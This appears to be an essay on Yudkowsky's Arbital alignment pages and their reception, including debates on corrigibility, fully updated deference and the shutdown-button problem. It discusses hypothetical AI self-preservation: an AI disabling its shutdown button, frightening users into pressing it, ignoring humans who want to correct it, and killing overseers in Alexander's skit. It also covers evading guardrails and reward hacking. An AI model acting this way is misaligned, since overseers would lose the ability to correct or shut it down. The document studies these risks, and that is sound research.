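Yudkowsky considers making the AI believe that observation could never settle which function is correct. This would conflict with the AI's reason for deferring, which is its belief that what people do depends on the correct function. If that belief is true, the AI can learn the function by watching them. If the uncertainty really were permanent, the AI would eventually stop investigating and maximize a weighted average of the candidate functions, behaving just like an AI with a fixed goal.

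None of this matters if the AI ends up with the right values, because people would have no need to shut it down. Yudkowsky worries that every learning rule anyone knows how to write leads to the wrong values. He thinks a corrigible AI would somehow have to believe that its own reasoning about its goal will go wrong however much evidence it gathers. He compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Yudkowsky suggests the comparison as a direction for research and does not claim that it solves the problem.

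The blogger Scott Alexander explained the argument to a wider audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In an assistance game, an AI tries to maximize a person's utility function, which it must infer from that person's behavior. Alexander took a very long time to understand the Arbital page, and he presented its argument as a skit in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The humans argue that the AI should let them shut it down, since only they know which color that is. The AI asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills them, and makes red paperclips.

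Russell replied that this AI could exist only if its designers had ruled out, from the start, every possibility except paperclips in a few colors. He said a sensible AI would begin with a much wider range of possibilities and act cautiously while narrowing them down. In his model, the AI can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off. Announcing the plan is best unless the AI already knows what the person will decide. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring, even if it is still uncertain, once more evidence is no longer worth collecting, and that it can foresee this.

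They also disagreed about how much a small error matters. Alexander claimed that the argument applies even if the AI's values differ from human values by only 0.1%. Russell replied that people would then still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky is more careful than Alexander on the Arbital page, where he acknowledges that a slight difference might not lead to conflict, for instance if the AI would lose more by fighting than the difference is worth.

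Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument works; otherwise, Russell's does. This seems right, and it makes the Arbital argument narrower than it first appears. The argument shows that uncertainty cannot make up for a bad method of learning values, but gives little reason to think that every method will be bad.

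The exchange is better evidence of Arbital's influence than anything in AGI Ruin. Alexander worked from the Arbital page itself, and Russell, who founded the research program the page criticized, wrote a detailed response. Alexander had ties to Yudkowsky, with whom he published a dialogue about AGI's goals a few months later, but Russell led a separate group with its own approach. Russell was not persuaded and thought that MIRI had misunderstood his proposal.

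### Yudkowsky's writing in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares had no room for their work on corrigibility in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they described that work in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page of the online supplement. The page is about an AI that follows instructions but shuts down when somebody presses a button.

If a shutdown button replaces one utility function with another, the AI has reason to disable the button, because the switch would be bad for its current goal. A programmer might instead write a single function that rewards obedience before the button is pressed and a clean shutdown afterwards. But if shutting down is the easier way to score well, the AI has reason to frighten its user into pressing the button. Scaling the rewards so that the AI expects the same score either way works only until the next setback, when the AI expects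 less reward from obedience and would rather be shut down. MIRI held workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, but none of them found a really good answer.

Near the end, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI that learns its preferences could go wrong. It might work out what its learning process will eventually conclude and then "ignore the frantically waving humans" who say they made a mistake. This is the problem of fully updated deference, though they don't call it that. They still use the terms "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", but they regret the name "shutdown problem" and would now prefer something like "preference-learning problem".

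Raemon reposted this page with two other parts of the supplement in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). In one of those other parts, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the kind of thinking that solves hard problems also finds ways around a programmer's guardrails. This is close to Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy" and would apply naturally to today's AI agents, but they do not use that term. They also call corrigibility "anti-natural", the word Yudkowsky used in point 23 of AGI Ruin.

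Yudkowsky has since coined new names for the argument about having only one try. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) expands on point 3 with examples from war and space travel. NASA could send new software by radio to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, but a 1982 update to the battery software accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not correct the mistake. Yudkowsky splits the problem into several "curses", including Novelty and Ruin, much as he had named Goodhart's Curse on Arbital. His twenty most recent LessWrong posts as of May 2026 went back to late 2022, and only the reposted supplement had one of the Arbital terms discussed here, "corrigibility", in its title.

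A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* used Arbital as a record of what Yudkowsky had predicted. The commenter quoted the page on strategic awareness and argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, already met its criteria. If the page was right, developers should already have needed a solution to problems like shutdown, but the commenter thought the language models of the time mostly had other faults, and asked whether anyone really expected Sonnet 4.5 to hack into Anthropic to avoid being replaced. Someone replied that a model that understood its situation would know such an attack would fail, and would try something else.

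## What readers and builders said about the pages' style and unfinished state

Before 2025, people had to read Yudkowsky's alignment pages on a slow site with many gaps. Readers, staff and would-be writers described their experience of the site, mostly in LessWrong comments. They discussed at length why it stalled but said very little about the writing.

### The state of the site

LessWrong's announcement of the move, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, invited readers to work on "stubs, redlinks, or otherwise incomplete pages". A stub has little more than a title and a line or two of text. Much of the alignment section's long outline of safety problems never became articles, and even the full page on Goodhart's Curse lacks exact conditions for the curse.

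Some readers avoided the slow loading by using a copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong. The copy lacked many of Arbital's features, including the control for switching between lenses, so readers who found a page too hard could easily miss a simpler version.

Newcomers had trouble finding out what Arbital was. A commenter on *Arbital postmortem* complained that the site had no "about" page and described itself only as a hybrid of a blog and a wiki. Someone else searched Google for links to Arbital from LessWrong's main site and found none. In reply, a reader pointed to their own post, which linked to "Rescuing the utility function", a page arguing that people should probably go on valuing love and fun after they learn what these are made of. But this reader had found the alignment pages by accident, through a mention on another forum.

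One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky was keeping the site quiet on purpose, presumably until the product was ready. The commenter reasoned that he could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing the best essays on Facebook once a month. If that is right, the low readership of those years is weak evidence about the quality of the pages.

LessWrong's team now holds edits to a much higher standard on the better imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. Anyone who wants to make large changes can write a new lens instead, which may replace the original if enough readers prefer it. This protects Yudkowsky's pages from being rewritten by many editors, but it also means his arguments from 2016 will probably stay as they are.

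### Why so few people wrote for it

Andreev's explanation begins with a circular problem. Writers wanted readers, readers wanted good pages, and the site needed writers to produce those pages. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or much liked doing it. He later thought they should have tried to recruit people who already had blogs and audiences. When he emailed more than a hundred mathematics bloggers about Arbital 2.0, a good number were enthusiastic.

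The pages were also hard to write, because each had to work as a separate module that the software was supposed to combine with others into a coherent course. The team spent a long time trying to make about 30 pages fit together exactly right. Andreev thought that more pages and more writers would have settled many of the team's internal debates.

Much of Arbital's software suited only Yudkowsky. Andreev knew the advice that a startup can begin by building for a single user if later users will be similar, but hardly anyone writes explanations as long and complex as Yudkowsky's, except perhaps people who write college textbooks. At Yudkowsky's request, Andreev built a question-and-answer system, which got almost no use, and a way for people to run their own private Arbital. Andreev often joked that they would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. Building for Yudkowsky's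 needs helps explain why the alignment section kept growing when the rest of the site had stalled, and why so few other people added to it.

In 2016 the team asked Qiaochu Yuan for mathematics pages, but Yuan made only a few small edits and explained why in the comments. Yuan found it almost too easy to write answers on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site where somebody else picks the topic, the answerer can see what that person is confused about, and thanks and votes arrive quickly. To Yuan, writing for Arbital seemed more like writing for Wikipedia, with no credit and no particular reader in mind.

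Yuan also disliked both ways of contributing to a long sequence of pages. Someone who wrote only a few would have to rely on other people's explanations without having checked them, and match their framing of the subject. Someone who wrote them all would have to remember everything the reader had learned so far and guess where an imaginary reader would get stuck. Yuan would have preferred to be asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie.

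This made Andreev more convinced that collaborative explanation cannot easily work. Another commenter asked how Wikipedia manages it. A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter replied that most of Wikipedia's writers belong to a dedicated community, in which good work brings feedback, responsibility and even power. The member saw almost no sign that Arbital's team had considered this. Andreev largely agreed, but said that Eric Bruylant, who had worked with the Wikipedia community, had done some of this part-time for Arbital.

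Yudkowsky replied that he had designed incentives for writers from the start, but that the team ran out of time to build them. He had never expected the versions that did exist to attract many users, and had told the team so. Readers asked him what the incentives were but apparently got no answer.

Yudkowsky, who had designed the site, and Andreev, who had struggled for years to build it, were not neutral witnesses. Yuan had much less at stake and gave reasons that partly support each of their accounts. Better incentives might have made up for the lack of thanks and votes, but would not have made it any safer to rely on other people's pages.

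Another commenter concluded that nobody had really tried Yudkowsky's design. Andreev saw a good case for this, and guessed that the team had built about 15% of it. But he thought nobody could try the rest without Yudkowsky, because the exact design existed only in his head. Oliver Habryka, who worked at Arbital for a time and went on to lead LessWrong, said that Yudkowsky's notes and several long conversations had not been enough to convey the design, and that people who had studied both would still quickly propose things that Yudkowsky considered very bad ideas.

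### Criticism of the writing

Hardly any of these complaints were about the alignment pages. Yuan was turning down an invitation to write mathematics, and Andreev was criticizing features and how the company chose them. Direct criticism of the alignment pages' length, coined words or informal arguments is hard to find.

A few sympathetic readers found the pages difficult, including Scott Alexander and the LessWrong reader who gave up on "Pivotal act". The LessWrong team described the second half of *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* as less accessible, of less general interest, or both. Several people who commented on the import disliked the software's term "lens" and suggested "version" or "perspective". Christiano's is still the main objection to the assumptions about how AI would be built, and Yudkowsky answered it on the page itself.

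The nearest thing to an outside critique is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and does not discuss Arbital. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open by remarking that their critics expect the company's efforts to destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares rarely define their concepts precisely, that they explain them through stories whose meaning is unclear, and that they failed to anticipate language models.

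The criticism that the writing is imprecise applies less to Arbital than it may to the book. "Nearest unblocked strategy" has a long story about heroin, but it also states its claim in symbols and lists the conditions under which the claim should hold. Yudkowsky tried to protect the meanings of some of his terms because he feared people would use them loosely. The complaint about evidence is more serious for Arbital, since the page's main example is imaginary.

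Barnett and colleagues also argue that OpenAI's models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them. This seems to contradict the page. Yudkowsky could answer that he expected patches to work at first and to fail only when the AI could consider more plans. The page does predict this, which means successful patches are only weak evidence against his theory, and the essay calls this sort of reply unfalsifiable.

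The two sides are closer on reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well. Barnett and colleagues accept that it is among the most plausible future risks because it already happens. If developers block one such method and the AI then finds a slightly different one, it is doing roughly what the Arbital page describes. So today's systems can provide evidence about part of Yudkowsky's argument, though not about whether such behavior would ever kill anyone.

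### Whether Arbital's failure counts against similar projects

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* suggested turning Yudkowsky's list into an interactive story. The reader would try to align an AI by choosing among approaches, each branching into more specific ones. Every path would end in everyone's death, with a detailed explanation of what went wrong. The story would gain new branches whenever a player was unconvinced, and could have separate versions for machine learning specialists and the general public.

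This is a good deal like Arbital, with its lenses for different readers and its plan to keep each public argument in one place. A reply made the comparison bluntly: "Arbital was meant to support galaxy-brained attempts like this; Arbital failed." ("Galaxy-brained" is slang for too clever by half.)

The person who had suggested the story asked whether Arbital was poorly suited to such projects or whether people had tried several there without success. As far as this person knew, Arbital was mostly a collection of linked articles. A short, easily explored tree of arguments that puts the reader in the position of someone trying to solve the problem might be more persuasive, even with similar content. Someone browsing a wiki can skip the page that answers their objection, whereas the story would take them to it as soon as they chose the approach they believed in.

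Another commenter argued that Arbital's failure was weak evidence about other projects, because Arbital had depended on many things going right at once, with one particular team at one time and place. The commenter would take the failure more seriously if many similar projects had also failed, and someone who had worked on Arbital agreed. Andreev had found many failed projects before he started, but most were hobbies, and he came to think that none had attempted what Arbital did.

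The person who suggested the story was not confident in it either. People in other fields had built large databases of counterarguments but, as far as this person knew, had never convinced anybody with them. A language model could answer each player's own proposal, but the person worried that players would ignore it because they would know it did not understand the subject. That worry was reasonable in 2022 but is much less so now.

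### Favorable verdicts

Some readers admired the alignment pages long before LessWrong took them over. One commenter on *Arbital postmortem* called them amazing and said they were better than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and almost anything else at giving someone a concrete understanding of AI safety.

In 2025 the LessWrong team suggested that the pages had found too few readers because the platform never took off. A LessWrong moderator later "curated" *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, or picked it out for special attention, and wrote in the notice that the pages were still excellent after eight to ten years.

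The notice also describes how the pages helped its writer, who already knew about the orthogonality thesis and corrigibility, understand them more clearly. "Epistemic and instrumental efficiency" was new to the writer, who found it useful for thinking about increasingly powerful AI. The page on it replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a stricter standard, roughly that the AI never makes a mistake you could have predicted. A companion page applies the idea to the question of whether a corporation is a superintelligence.

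This is a small but definite case of a page changing how someone thinks about AI, and is worth more than general praise. Still, the writer was promoting pages that LessWrong had just put effort into importing. The other comments on the reading list were mostly about broken links, typos and forum features. On the import announcement, one person wanted to dispute an argument in "Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals", but the comment button replaced the article with a request for proposed changes to the page.

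Nearly all these people were regular users of a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Their accounts are good evidence of what it was like to use Arbital and what some committed readers gained from it, but weak evidence of how the pages struck anyone else, because a stranger who disliked the style could stop reading. One commenter, who seems to have been closer to an ordinary reader, had given up on understanding Bayes' rule until Arbital's guide taught it to them and their daughter. But Andreev could not tell whether Arbital's format had helped the guide's readers or Yudkowsky had just written it well.

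### The lack of a standard text

Barnett and colleagues opened their essay by complaining that their critics offered "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier asked for a canonical source for the argument that AGI would be ruinous, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, responded in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). As the title suggests, he did not think the real case had that form. He thought people expected ruin because of many separate considerations, each of which made it more probable.

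In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for failing to write a well-organized list. He said that people arrive with various ideas about why humanity would survive AGI, that each wants their own objection answered first, and that some are loudly upset if it isn't. Arbital was supposed to solve almost exactly this problem by giving each reader a path suited to what they already knew and believed. Five years after the company gave up on that plan, he published one list in the same order for everyone and apologized for it.

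The complaint is therefore a sign that the alignment pages did not become the place where people go to find or attack the case for AI risk. But even a finished Arbital might not have satisfied Barnett and colleagues, since a large set of linked pages is not a single text. When another user reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that critics can respond to several texts at once, as academics routinely do. Someone else objected to the essay's demand for empirical evidence and linked to a page on LessWrong's wiki about "logical rudeness". Yudkowsky had hoped people would link to Arbital pages in this way, but the commenter had his older essays in mind.
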